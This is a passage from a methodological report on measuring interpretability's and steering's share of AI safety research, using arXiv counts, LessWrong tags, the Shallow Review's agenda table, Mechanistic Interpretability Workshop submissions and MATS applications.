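The choice of database can matter more than any of this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, searched Scopus, a commercial index of academic publications, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability". It found 9 publications from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The arXiv search, which used wider terms, found 125 and 257. The difference in terms explains some of the gap, and Scopus may not yet have listed all the 2024 papers when the review searched it in April 2025. Still, anyone using Scopus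 alone would have concluded that very few people worked on the topic.

#### Cross-listing and the choice of denominator

Authors can list an arXiv paper in several categories, and arXiv's search returns it under each one. In September 2026, artificial intelligence (cs.AI) had 6,008 papers, machine learning (cs.LG) had 5,730 and language processing (cs.CL) had 2,880. These add up to 14,618, but that total includes many papers two or three times. An analyst should count each paper's identifier only once. Counting papers only by primary category also avoids duplicates, but it would miss papers such as an interpretability paper filed mainly under computer vision.

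arXiv categories are also poor denominators because they grow at different rates. Contaldi (2026) fitted trends to monthly arXiv submissions from January 2022 to November 2025 and found growth of 47% a year in cs.AI but only 18% in cs.LG. Interpretability papers in the *Genealogy* search grew 8.1-fold between 2022 and 2025. At those trend rates, interpretability's share rose about fivefold relative to cs.LG and 2.6-fold relative to cs.AI, but its share of the safety papers fell by 9%. All three figures are accurate, but only the comparison with safety papers bears on whether interpretability is crowding out other safety research.

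"Safety papers" can mean very different things. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a broad definition and counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. The 309 interpretability papers in the *Genealogy* search from 2020 to 2023 would be less than 1% of that total. This would understate the topic's share, since ETO's definition also includes many explainability papers that the narrower search excludes. ETO's total also contains some errors. ETO trained its classifier with labelling rules that had to be right at least 74% of the time on a development set, so some rules could have been wrong for up to about a quarter of the papers they labelled.

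#### Following citations instead of words

Grouping papers by their citation links avoids relying on their vocabulary. Before the recent boom, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a map built this way. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want. Acharya (2022), one of its two authors, describes eight clusters with a significant amount of research in these areas. Because the researchers chose the three areas in advance, the clusters could show how each was developing but not interpretability's share of all safety research.

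*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer version of the idea. Its author started with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about safety. This method can find a paper on sparse autoencoders that never mentions safety, but the results depend on the starting list. If the list has too many interpretability papers, later papers that build on them will be overrepresented too. A newcomer's paper that doesn't cite the standard works won't appear at all. The author notes that blog posts and anything not on arXiv are underrepresented.

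### Finding the steering papers

The conference totals count papers on steering under other categories, probably mostly interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists steering vectors among the methods it covers, alongside sparse autoencoders and the analysis of circuits within a network. *Genealogy* also treats activation steering as part of interpretability. But a classifier that must pick one topic per paper might choose alignment training for a paper on steering a model towards honesty, and safeguards for one on steering it to refuse harmful requests.

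The Tracker's makers publish a searchable list of all 2,328 safety papers, which makes a count feasible. Useful search terms include "steering vector", "activation steering", "activation engineering", "activation addition", "representation engineering", "control vector" and "inference-time intervention", which can all refer to the same basic method. Searching for "steering" alone also returns papers on self-driving cars and, on arXiv, quantum physics. "Steerable" is part of the name of a type of network designed to respond predictably when an image rotates.

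"Steerability" is the hardest competing term to filter out, because papers about it are often about language models too. It usually means how readily a model adopts a requested style, opinion or persona by any technique, including prompting alone. Someone therefore has to check whether the work in each matching paper involved altering the model's activations.

Even after that check, someone has to judge how central steering is to each paper, because many interpretability researchers steer a model only to check that a feature means what they think it means. A careful count would give two figures, one for papers whose main contribution is steering and another for all papers that use it. It would also record steering as a label separate from a paper's topic, because adding an eighteenth topic would take papers away from the other 17 and change the concentration indices.

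The combined share of interpretability and steering may not be much higher than interpretability's alone, because only steering papers currently under other topics would add to it. For example, if 150 of the Tracker's papers were mainly about steering, with 100 already under interpretability and 50 under other topics, the combined share would be 30.4%, compared with 28.2% for interpretability.

*Whose Safety?* has data that could test this guess. Its language model labelled each paper's methods as well as its topic, and the possible method labels include "internal analysis" and "inference intervention", which covers changes made while a model runs. A paper with both labels is a good candidate for steering. The published tables don't say how many papers have both, but they show that 37.6% of safety papers, or about 820, analyse model internals. The interpretability group has only 779 papers,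 so at least 40 or so of the papers that analyse internals must be under other topics.

*The Guardrail*, a website that follows AI safety research, could supply a running count for new preprints. Each day a language model sorts new arXiv papers into ten areas, including mechanistic interpretability, and adds labels from a list of 52 more specific tags. Steering isn't one of the ten areas, so counting steering papers would require using the specific tags or searching the summaries.

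### Papers written with AI help

Recent counts may include papers that exist only because AI has made them easier to produce. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The number of interpretability papers could therefore double while the number of people working on the topic grows much less.

The clearest surge, however, was outside AI research. Contaldi compared submissions from December 2025 to September 2026 with each field's earlier trend. Papers with no computer science label were 17% above trend, and mathematics papers were 27% above. Machine learning papers were only 5.5% above, while cs.AI papers were 5% below and cs.CL papers were 21% below. He links the surge to AI agents released in late 2025 that could carry out long research tasks on their own.

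This doesn't rule out inflation in the AI categories. Researchers were already using chatbots to write papers during the years used to calculate the trend, so the baseline includes any steady increase from that source. Growth of 47% a year is also hard for any category to sustain. If the underlying growth of cs.AI slowed and AI-written papers made up part of the difference, the total could still fall below the trend line.

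Estimates of how much language models increase individual researchers' output are disputed. Contaldi describes a 2025 study in which scientists who began drafting with language models posted 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. The study dated each scientist's adoption from the first month when one of their abstracts looked AI-written. Critics pointed out that scientists are more likely to have such an abstract in a month when they post many papers. They also found that the method produces an apparent increase in output even with placebo adoption dates.

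Survey papers are an especially easy way to inflate the paper count of a fashionable topic. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) collected 10,063 computer science surveys posted to arXiv from 2020 to 2024 and found rapid growth, with signs that AI had written some of them. More than five surveys of the same protocol for connecting models to outside tools appeared within about a month. A measure of how much new research a topic attracts should therefore count surveys separately.

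Shares are less vulnerable than totals because inflation affects both the topic and the field. Let s be interpretability's share without AI help. If AI help multiplies the number of interpretability papers by a and the number of other safety papers by b, the measured share is

as / (as + b(1 − s)).

When a and b are equal, they cancel and the share is correct, no matter how inflated the totals are. Suppose instead that the true share is 30% and that AI help increases interpretability papers by 50% and other safety papers by 30%. The interpretability count would be 50% too high, but the measured share would rise only to about 33%.

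A large difference between topics in the size of the increase could still distort the share. In an extreme case that uses the two ends of the disputed range, an 89% increase for interpretability and a 24% increase for everything else would make a true share of 30% appear as 40%. If the increases were reversed, it would appear as 22%. Some difference is plausible, since Contaldi found the strongest surge in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. An AI agent can run interpretability experiments on a small open model far more easily than it can recruit people for a study of human oversight.

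Conference review offers only partial protection. Acceptance rates at the Tracker's three conferences stayed between 20% and 30% as submissions grew, so more submissions still led to more accepted papers. Contaldi found no visible drop in submissions during the first three weeks of arXiv's new limit. It would still help to mark the date in any arXiv series that extends past September 2026, since the limit could affect topics differently if some have more authors who post several papers a month.

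## What do forum posts and annual reviews of the field add?

Forum posts record early, informal and negative results that may never reach a conference, and annual reviews divide interpretability into smaller topics. On the forum LessWrong, the number of posts about sparse autoencoders fell by more than half in 2025, while the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the main conferences was still increasing. The most detailed recent review lists more work on sparse autoencoders and related methods than on any other interpretability topic, but this work makes up only about a fifth of its interpretability entries.

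### Early and negative results

LessWrong is a public discussion site where AI safety has long been a major subject. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site where only approved members can post, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Adding the two sites' post totals would count those posts twice.

LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* begins with an interim report from December 2022. A post presenting a full paper on the method followed nine months later. In a March 2024 post on the list, a researcher reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the game Othello. A year later, Google DeepMind's team posted the negative results that led it to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Five titles on the list describe the work as a replication, and an analyst looking for duplicated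 research could start with those posts.

The first 170 posts on the list, as it stood on 24 April 2026, divide by year as follows.

| Year | Posts tagged "sparse autoencoders" | Posts with a score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 19 | 19 |
| 2024 | 100 | 86 |
| 2025 | 41 | 30 |
| 2026 (to 24 April) | 9 | 2 |

Google DeepMind's post cannot explain the whole decline, which began earlier. There were about eight posts a month in 2024. In 2025 there were nearly six a month before the team published its results on 26 March, and fewer than three a month afterwards. Some researchers may also have moved to related methods without using the tag, or stopped posting on LessWrong.

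Forum counts miss informal work published elsewhere unless someone links to it on a forum. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team uses *Circuits Updates* (2026), on its own website, to share minor findings it is unlikely to turn into papers. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

### Counting posts by tag

LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, run on the same software. Its public interface lets a program download every post with its date, tags and score. *EA EDA* (2024) shows how to use this interface to analyse the EA Forum. The author downloaded the forum's posts on 6 May 2024 and counted how often each tag appeared on posts from 2023. The data did not include posts deleted before the download.

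Most posts have several tags, so the tags' shares of posts add up to more than 100% and can all rise together. A tag's share of posts is its share of all tag uses multiplied by the average number of tags per post. On the EA Forum, that average rose from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023. A tag that stayed at 10% of tag uses would therefore have gone from 16% of posts to 39%, even though its use had not grown relative to other tags.

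Tags also fall out of use. The EA Forum's "AI risk" tag peaked in mid-2022 and then gave way to "AI safety", so tracking only the first tag would show a decline in a subject that was growing.

On LessWrong, readers can add tags to other people's posts, sometimes days after publication. Sam Marks published a post about interpretability and oversight on 18 April 2024. According to the site's tag logs, another user added the interpretability tag within about a day, and a third, Neel Nanda, added the more specific sparse autoencoders tag a few days later. A count of posts by tag on the last day of a month would miss some of that month's posts, so the trend would appear to dip at the end.

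Tags can also be too inclusive. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* tag, which covers the broader topic, includes a February 2026 post about making an AI meditate. It also includes Nanda's series on open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which he published as ten posts over the winter of 2022–23. A count of posts treats that series as ten contributions, so authors are worth counting too.

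Grouping tags automatically does not solve these problems. One such grouping of Alignment Forum posts from late 2022 placed 321 of 1,446 posts in a branch that included interpretability. The branch also covered language models, OpenAI and acausal trade (a theory of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate), so 321 is of little use as a count of interpretability posts.

Researchers can also ignore tags and sort posts by their text. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues did this for a collection of alignment papers and forum posts. They found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Their study predates the first post on the sparse autoencoder list, so it can serve only as a baseline for the later surge.

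#### Votes and links to papers

Some analysts weight posts by their votes, on the theory that popular posts matter more. This can change the ranking of topics. In *EA EDA*, AI safety was the most common tag in 2023 but came third by both total score and number of comments. Three of the five tags with the highest average score were for criticism of the movement's organisations, culture or work. The author concludes that scores measure engagement more than approval.

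Two of the most popular posts about interpretability argue against relying on it. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" and "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" each had 334 points when LessWrong listed them in April 2026. A total weighted by votes would count both as enthusiasm for the topic. It would also count a single post with 675 points, about strange words that made ChatGPT-era models misbehave, as much as 22 ordinary posts with about 30 points each.

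Scores also differ between LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. An April 2023 update on sparse autoencoders has 61 points on LessWrong but 30 in the Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* list. An analyst has to use one site's scores throughout.

A minimum score is more useful than a weighted total because it removes posts that almost nobody valued. Among the interpretability posts examined in the next part, 5 of 181 (3%) from 2023 had one point or less, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) from early 2026. Newer posts have had less time to collect votes, but a rise this large suggests that raw counts now include many more posts that readers ignored or disliked.

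Some posts only announce a paper. Nine entries on the sparse autoencoder list link directly to arXiv, and others present papers in the text. These posts help date a result, but anyone combining forum posts with papers should count each piece of work once.

### The yearly count that nobody has published

There seems to be no published yearly count of interpretability posts on either forum. LessWrong's list of these posts, which had roughly 1,070 entries on 7 April 2026, allows a partial count. Of 641 posts from different parts of the list, 181 are from 2023, 127 from 2024 and 157 from 2025. The 641 posts are not a random sample, so these counts cannot show whether the topic grew or shrank on the forum.

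The forum counts can still set an upper limit on the growth in posts. If all of the remaining 430 or so posts were from 2025, that year's total would be about 587, or 3.2 times the 181 from 2023. The number of interpretability preprints that *A genealogy of AI safety* found on arXiv grew 5.3-fold over the same two years. Even on the most favourable assumption, forum posting grew more slowly than preprints. Much of the newer research probably comes from people who do not use LessWrong, which makes the forum a less complete record than it was in 2023.

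A proper count would start with every LessWrong post from 2020 to 2025 that has the general AI tag. Using all posts as the denominator would be misleading, because posts about AI surged from April 2022 while other subjects stayed about level. The download should happen at least three months after the last date covered, to allow for tags added late.

An interpretability post would be one with the interpretability tag or a more specific tag such as "sparse autoencoders", counted once however many of these it has. To calculate shares that add up to 100%, the analyst would first group the tags into a fixed list of research topics. If post p belongs to tₚ topics, it contributes 1/tₚ to each of them. Interpretability's share in a year with N posts is then

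s = (1/N) Σ 1/tₚ,

where the sum covers that year's interpretability posts. Posts without any research topic would need a category of their own.

Results should be given separately for all posts, posts with at least ten points, and posts that are also on the Alignment Forum. Posts that only link to a paper need their own column. Someone should also read a random sample of about 200 AI posts per year, half with an interpretability tag and half without, to estimate how many tags are wrong or missing. A count of posts about steering would use the same download, plus text searches to find those that lack a specific tag.

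### What the Shallow Review covers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in an annual series by Arb Research, a small research group. It sorts papers and posts into about 70 research agendas, each a cluster of work with similar methods, aims or people. For most agendas it gives the aim, some of the researchers and the main criticisms, and it often estimates how many people work on them. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

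The review covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to *Methodology*, a page on its website, the reviewers gathered all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, and arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They added every paper by about 120 safety researchers, along with links from newsletters, conferences and social media. A language model filtered the links and suggested agendas for them, then people went through the remaining links by hand.

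The team collected more than 3,000 links and kept about 800. Elsewhere, the same page gives the figures as more than 2,000 and about 700, so the totals are approximate.

*White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202 entries under 14 agendas. Dividing by 800 gives interpretability roughly a quarter of the review, slightly less than its share of safety papers at conferences. The true share may be a little lower, because the same work can appear under more than one agenda. At least nine titles appear under more than one interpretability agenda, and one of them, a post about detecting deception, appears three times, so the 202 entries represent at most 192 separate works.

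Steering is a much smaller topic. Activation engineering has 15 entries, and the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) page lists four more under "steering", outside interpretability. Together, these 19 entries make up about 2% of the review. That share may be too high, since only one of the four extra titles clearly describes changing activations. Of the other three, one changes a model's weights, one tests how readily reward models adapt to different values, and one screens prompts. But the count also misses some steering papers listed under different agendas, including one about steering with sparse autoencoders.

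### Concentration within interpretability

The next table shows each agenda's share of the 202 entries beside Arb Research's estimate of the number of full-time equivalents working on it. The staff percentages use the midpoint of each estimated range.

| Agenda | What researchers try to do | Entries | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Split activations into features, mainly with sparse autoencoders | 44 (21.8%) | 50–100 (11.4%) |
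| Reverse engineering | Find the computations inside a model | 33 (16.3%) | 100–200 (22.8%) |
| Other interpretability | Various | 19 (9.4%) | 30–60 (6.8%) |
| Activation engineering | Steer a model | 15 (7.4%) | 20–100 (9.1%) |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structures form in training | 14 (6.9%) | 10–50 (4.6%) |
| Representation structure | Find geometric patterns in activations | 13 (6.4%) | 10–50 (4.6%) |
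| Data attribution | Trace behaviour to training data | 12 (5.9%) | 30–60 (6.8%) |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect dishonest answers | 11 (5.4%) | 10–50 (4.6%) |
| Monitoring concepts | Watch for ideas such as deception in activations | 11 (5.4%) | 50–100 (11.4%) |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Read what a model knows but does not say | 9 (4.5%) | 20–40 (4.6%) |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 9 (4.5%) | 10–30 (3.0%) |
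| Human inductive biases | Connect human and machine learning | 6 (3.0%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Causal abstractions | Match a network to a simpler causal model | 3 (1.5%) | 10–30 (3.0%) |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to specific safety problems | 3 (1.5%) | 30–60 (6.8%) |

The Herfindahl index of the entries is 0.112, which gives an effective number of 8.9 topics. Sparse coding and reverse engineering together have 38% of the entries, but the index is fairly low because the rest are spread across twelve other agendas. Sparse coding is only about 5.5% of the whole review, though that is still large for a single agenda. By comparison, the Shallow Review's *Evals* (2025) page lists 34 entries for capability evaluations, which test what a model can do.

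Using staff midpoints instead gives almost the same result, an index of 0.110 and an effective number of 9.1. But the largest agenda is now reverse engineering, with twice the share of sparse coding. This may be because a sparse autoencoder project takes less work to finish and publish than an attempt to reverse-engineer a computation. If so, counting papers would overstate how many people work on sparse autoencoders.

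The staffing ranges are too wide to establish this. If sparse coding had 50 people and every other agenda were at the top of its range, sparse coding would have 5.7% of the staff. With 100 people and every other agenda at the bottom, it would have 23%, slightly more than its share of entries.

The ranges add up to between 384 and 934 people in interpretability, but this total probably counts some of them twice. The review lists the same researchers and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff for both pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability. Counting that estimate only once lowers the total to between 354 and 874. Several people also appear under other agendas.

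The contrast with work outside interpretability is larger. Iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training and prompting it, has 43 entries, but Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense", mostly at AI companies. Interpretability has nearly five times as many entries, but its staff may be smaller, or larger by less than a factor of two. Company teams that improve commercial models publish much less of what they do, so a list of public work makes interpretability look like a larger part of the field than it is.

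#### How the reviewers' choices affect the figures

The review's division into agendas is partly a matter of judgement. It lists only three entries under pragmatic interpretability, but many of the 37 under activation engineering, lie detectors and concept monitoring would also fit that definition. The low count therefore doesn't show that few people have taken up the pragmatic style that Google DeepMind recommends.

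Merging the reverse engineering and representation structure agendas would also change the concentration figures, raising the Herfindahl index from 0.112 to 0.133 and lowering the effective number from 8.9 to 7.5. These merged figures count two papers twice because they already appear under both agendas.

The search method favours some work too. A new researcher's interpretability paper might contain none of the three arXiv search phrases, and its author would not be among the 120 researchers whose papers the team collected. It could then enter the review only through a forum post, a newsletter or another link. Papers using the word "steerability" could enter more easily, although many are not about changing activations. *Methodology* warns that leaving out a paper or person is not strong evidence that the work is unimportant. The reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to check the draft,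 which may have corrected some omissions in well-known areas.

### Why the annual totals do not measure growth

The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers attribute the last increase, which is 2.7-fold, to both growth in the field and a more thorough search. They estimate that the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, the better search would have increased the number of links by a factor of 2.2. But *Whose Safety?* found 2.2 times as many safety papers at conferences in 2025 as in 2024. If the review's subject matter grew that fast, the better search would have increased the number of links by a factor of only 1.2.

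Trends in individual agendas are even harder to measure, because the reviewers rebuild the taxonomy each year. In 2025 they replaced the main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box methods, which study a model from outside, and white-box methods, which look inside it. They also added an agenda called representation structure, with 13 entries. Similar work could have appeared under another heading in 2024, so this count does not show that the topic grew from nothing.

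Sorting the roughly 500 links from 2023 and 2024 into the 2025 agendas would give shares that can be compared across the three years. The 2025 search was more thorough, which would distort the comparison unless it found the same proportion of extra work on every topic. It probably did not, because it gave "steerability" special treatment and used a list of chosen researchers. The team has published its code and more than 3,000 candidate links, so an analyst could remove the links found only through those routes and see how much interpretability's share changes.

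## What do workshop submissions and acceptances show?

*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by the workshop's program chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), reports that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. That is a 5.6-fold increase, compared with 2.5-fold for ICML, which hosted the workshop in both years. The workshop now attracts far more papers than fit in its room, but that doesn't show the topic has too many researchers.

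### Why workshops pick up interest early

A workshop is a meeting on one subject, usually lasting a day, that runs alongside a larger conference and has its own call for papers and reviewers. The time between submission and presentation is short. For the 2026 edition, submissions closed on 8 May, authors received decisions on 12 June, and they presented on 10 July, nine weeks after the deadline.

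Workshops also accept less finished work. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took both four-page and eight-page papers, and invited negative results, software, datasets and coding tutorials. The workshop is non-archival, which means it does not formally publish its papers, so authors can still submit the same work to a conference.

A small topic is also easier to see at a workshop. Boris the Brave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, guessed that about half a dozen posters at the main conference, or 0.1% of the total, were about safety, and found much more safety work at the workshops. The guess is probably far too low, since the AI Safety Research Tracker's 6.1% safety share for that year would imply about 300 safety posters at NeurIPS. Even 300 would be easy to miss among 5,290 posters.

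Submissions measure interest better than acceptances do, because acceptances also depend on how many posters fit in the room, how many reviewers the organisers can find and how strict those reviewers are. But submissions still leave out projects that never reached a draft.

### The workshop's three editions

The next table compares the workshop's figures with submissions to its host conference. The 2024 conference total comes from *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* by Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics. The 2025 total comes from the fact sheet of NeurIPS (2025), and the 2026 total comes from Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a research group's announcement.

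| Edition | Workshop submissions | Workshop acceptances | Conference submissions | Workshop submissions per 1,000 at the conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, Vienna | 143 | 93 (65%) | 9,653 | 14.8 |
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | 320 | No total found | 21,575 | 14.8 |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 801 | No total found; about 200 in-person posters | 23,918 | 33.5 |

The 2026 figures that circulated on social media, just under 200 acceptances and a rate below 20%, are inconsistent, because 200 out of 801 submissions is 25%. The organisers' account suggests that the 200 came from the number of in-person poster slots, since the venue gave them roughly that many. They also accepted other papers that met their standard as virtual posters, so if they filled the in-person slots, the full acceptance rate was above 25%. Finding the exact rate would require counting the accepted papers on OpenReview,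 the website that many conferences and workshops use for submissions and reviews.

The only attendance figure is for 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say in their proposal for the third edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the second edition attracted more than 600 people. That was about 2.4% of the 24,500 who came to San Diego for the conference. Attendance measures curiosity more than research, since people can attend without having worked on the topic.

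Growth was much faster in the second interval than in the first. If S₁ and S₂ are the submissions at two deadlines t years apart, the annual growth factor is

(S₂/S₁)^(1/t).

Submissions grew 1.9-fold a year between the May 2024 and August 2025 deadlines, and 3.6-fold a year from then until May 2026.

The last column of the table shows the same break. Relative to the host conference, the workshop was no bigger in 2025 than in 2024, and then it more than doubled in 2026. The workshop grew 2.2-fold up to 2025, while safety papers at the main conferences doubled in the Tracker between 2024 and 2025. Up to that point, interpretability therefore seemed to be growing about as fast as the research around it. NeurIPS and ICML may draw different people, so comparing the two ICML editions is safer. The workshop would have received about 354 submissions in 2026 if it had only kept pace with ICML, and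 it received 447 more than that.

### What else could explain the extra papers

Some of the increase came from people submitting alone or submitting several papers. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions (about 13) in 2024 to 24% (about 190) in 2026, accounting for a little over a quarter of the total increase. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. A detector flagged more text as AI-generated in both groups' papers than in the average submission, so part of the growth may reflect papers becoming easier to write rather than more researchers. The organisers also rejected 59 papers before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the paper cited work that did not exist.

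These papers can't account for the whole excess. Removing every single-author paper and all of the 59 from the 2026 total, and nothing from the 2024 total, would still leave at least 550 submissions, 3.8 times the 2024 figure.

A rule change may explain some of the remaining gap. In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took papers under review elsewhere but barred those that a conference or journal had already accepted. Its 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited papers already accepted at ICML. For the rule change to explain the whole remaining gap, about 196 of the 550 would have to be such papers. That seems too many, given that *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* found only 100 papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" at five conferences in 2025. Its label was narrow, though, and nobody seems to have published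 the actual overlap between workshop and conference papers.

The overlap also means that adding workshop papers to conference papers or preprints would count some projects two or three times.

Short formats and a broad call for papers help explain the workshop's many submissions but explain less of the growth, because both were there from the start. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) also took short papers and promised an "expansive view" of what counted as progress. The effect of moving from Vienna to San Diego to Seoul is harder to judge. Some authors submit only where they can afford to travel or can get a visa. Dividing workshop submissions by conference submissions removes part of this effect, since the conference moved too, but interpretability researchers may live in different places from other ICML authors.

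#### Competition from other workshops

Interpretability researchers had other places to send their work. At ICML 2025, which the series skipped, the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) accepted 82 posters, some of them through a separate track for papers already accepted at ICML. The poster numbers run up to 160. If those are submission numbers, the workshop received at least 160 papers and accepted about half of them at most. NeurIPS 2025 held CogInterp, a workshop on interpreting the cognition of AI models, on the same day as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. At ICML 2026, only one other workshop had "interpretability" in its title. Part of the jump to 801 could therefore be papers that would previously have been split between two workshops.

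Of the 82 titles on the ICML 2025 workshop's poster list, 11 (13%) contain the word "steering" and eight mention sparse autoencoders, including three that mention both. The 13% figure probably overstates how common steering is in interpretability as a whole, because a workshop about practical uses will attract methods for changing what a model does.

BlackboxNLP, an older series, covers the interpretability of language models. Its *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025 but does not give the number of submissions. A good measure of demand would add up the submissions to all of these workshops and count each paper once.

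#### The conferences choose the workshops

A workshop exists only if a conference agrees to host it. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, describe how they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before. They first cut the list to about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. They then grouped similar proposals, compared them side by side and made some of the final choices by personal taste. They decided case by case whether to run a series again or give the subject to a new team.

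NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 conference in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. None of the 102 is called the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. The program does include *Interpretability as a Science* in Sydney and *Interpretability for Discovery* in Atlanta, but a count that tracks the series by name would miss them and show submissions falling from 801 to zero. The list shows only successful proposals, so it does not show whether the usual organisers applied.

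Workshop proposals are an even earlier sign of interest than papers, and at ICML 2026 a different topic stood out. At least 60 of the 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title. Many of these overlapped in their aims and even in their planned speakers, and the chairs accepted only a handful. This duplication is closer to crowding than a high submission count is. Neu and Paquette do not name interpretability among the oversubscribed subjects, but they give a proposal count only for agents.

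#### No other safety workshop to compare

The comparison with ICML shows that the workshop grew faster than machine learning in general, but showing that it also grew faster than the rest of safety research would require figures from a workshop on another safety topic. An obvious candidate is the workshop on technical AI governance, which covers tools such as evaluations and access controls and was hosted by ICML in 2025 and 2026. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei describe growing interest in the subject but give no submission numbers, and no other safety workshop seems to have published any.

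Public OpenReview data alone can't fill this gap, because most workshops reveal only accepted papers. Arditi and colleagues propose that workshops publish every submission with its authors' names once review is over, as the ICLR conference already does. They want to discourage careless papers, but the policy would also let an analyst sort rejected work by topic and compare workshops.

### What a low acceptance rate means

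Suppose a workshop receives S papers, a fraction q of them are good enough, and the room holds C posters. The in-person acceptance rate is then the smaller of q and C/S. The rate reflects the reviewers' standard if there is space for every good paper, and otherwise depends only on the size of the room and the number of submissions.

In 2024 the acceptance rate was 65%. If 65% of the 801 papers in 2026 had been good enough, the workshop would have had about 521 papers for 200 places. The in-person acceptance rate would have fallen to 25% with no change in the quality of the work. The share of papers that were good enough, q, may well have dropped, since papers that read as heavily AI-generated were much less likely to be accepted. But a rise in weak papers doesn't show that another capable researcher would add little.

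A low in-person rate therefore shows that demand exceeds capacity. The workshop is crowded for authors who want a place in the hall, because each additional good paper takes a place from another. But the rate doesn't measure the value of the research. A result is worth the same on a virtual poster, and a hall with 600 places would have raised the rate without changing the papers.

Conferences also set acceptance rates by policy. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 40 of 496 papers, about 8%, in a new track for position papers, partly to give each accepted author more attention. Its main track accepted 24.52%, on par with previous years according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A conference that accepts more papers as submissions grow can keep a steady rate even if one of its topics becomes badly crowded.

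Reviewer supply matters too. The workshop appealed for reviewers in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026, 742 papers remained after the early rejections, so three reviews for each would have meant 2,226 reviews. The detector flagged 17% of that year's reviews as entirely AI-generated. Among 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both AI-generated and human-written reviews, the AI-generated reviews gave recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average. Some decisions may therefore have depended on whether a person or an AI wrote the reviews.

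Reviewers' comments can be better evidence of a paper's value than the acceptance rate. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report that at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of submissions to the ICML 2025 workshop. By "actionable" they mean that the findings can guide a decision outside interpretability, such as how to train or edit a model. The figure is hard to interpret alone because reviewers at a workshop on practical use were looking for this fault, and a paper with more reviewers has more chances to receive the complaint. Orgad and colleagues also regard exploratory work with no immediate use as essential to the field. Using this measure to study crowding would require asking reviewers of other safety topics the same question and checking whether the share of papers judged insufficiently actionable rises as a topic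 grows.

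## What do applications to research training programs show?

In summer 2026, interpretability streams at the training program MATS drew more applicants each than streams on evaluations or control, mostly because MATS offered fewer interpretability streams. The program had decided two years earlier to support less interpretability, so its data are useful only if an analyst separates what applicants wanted from what MATS chose to offer.

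### How MATS matches applicants to mentors

Prospective mentors apply before scholars do. For the Winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS planned to take only 80 scholars. Twelve advisers from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers scored the mentors' applications from 1 to 10 and recommended how many scholars each mentor should supervise. MATS generally accepted mentors rated 7 or higher and chose some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

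New researchers, whom MATS used to call scholars and now calls fellows, then choose from the streams these mentors run. In summer 2026 they started by submitting a general application and choosing broad tracks. Anyone who passed the screening could apply to as many streams as they liked within those tracks. MATS's *Summer 2026* page compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Each stream ranked the people it wanted, and MATS made offers from those lists.

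Applications from would-be mentors show what established researchers want to supervise, and the list of accepted mentors shows what MATS and its advisers support. Newcomers' applications show which topics they want to work on, but only among the streams on offer. The number of scholars on each topic mixes these influences, so it is the hardest figure to interpret.

### The shift away from interpretability

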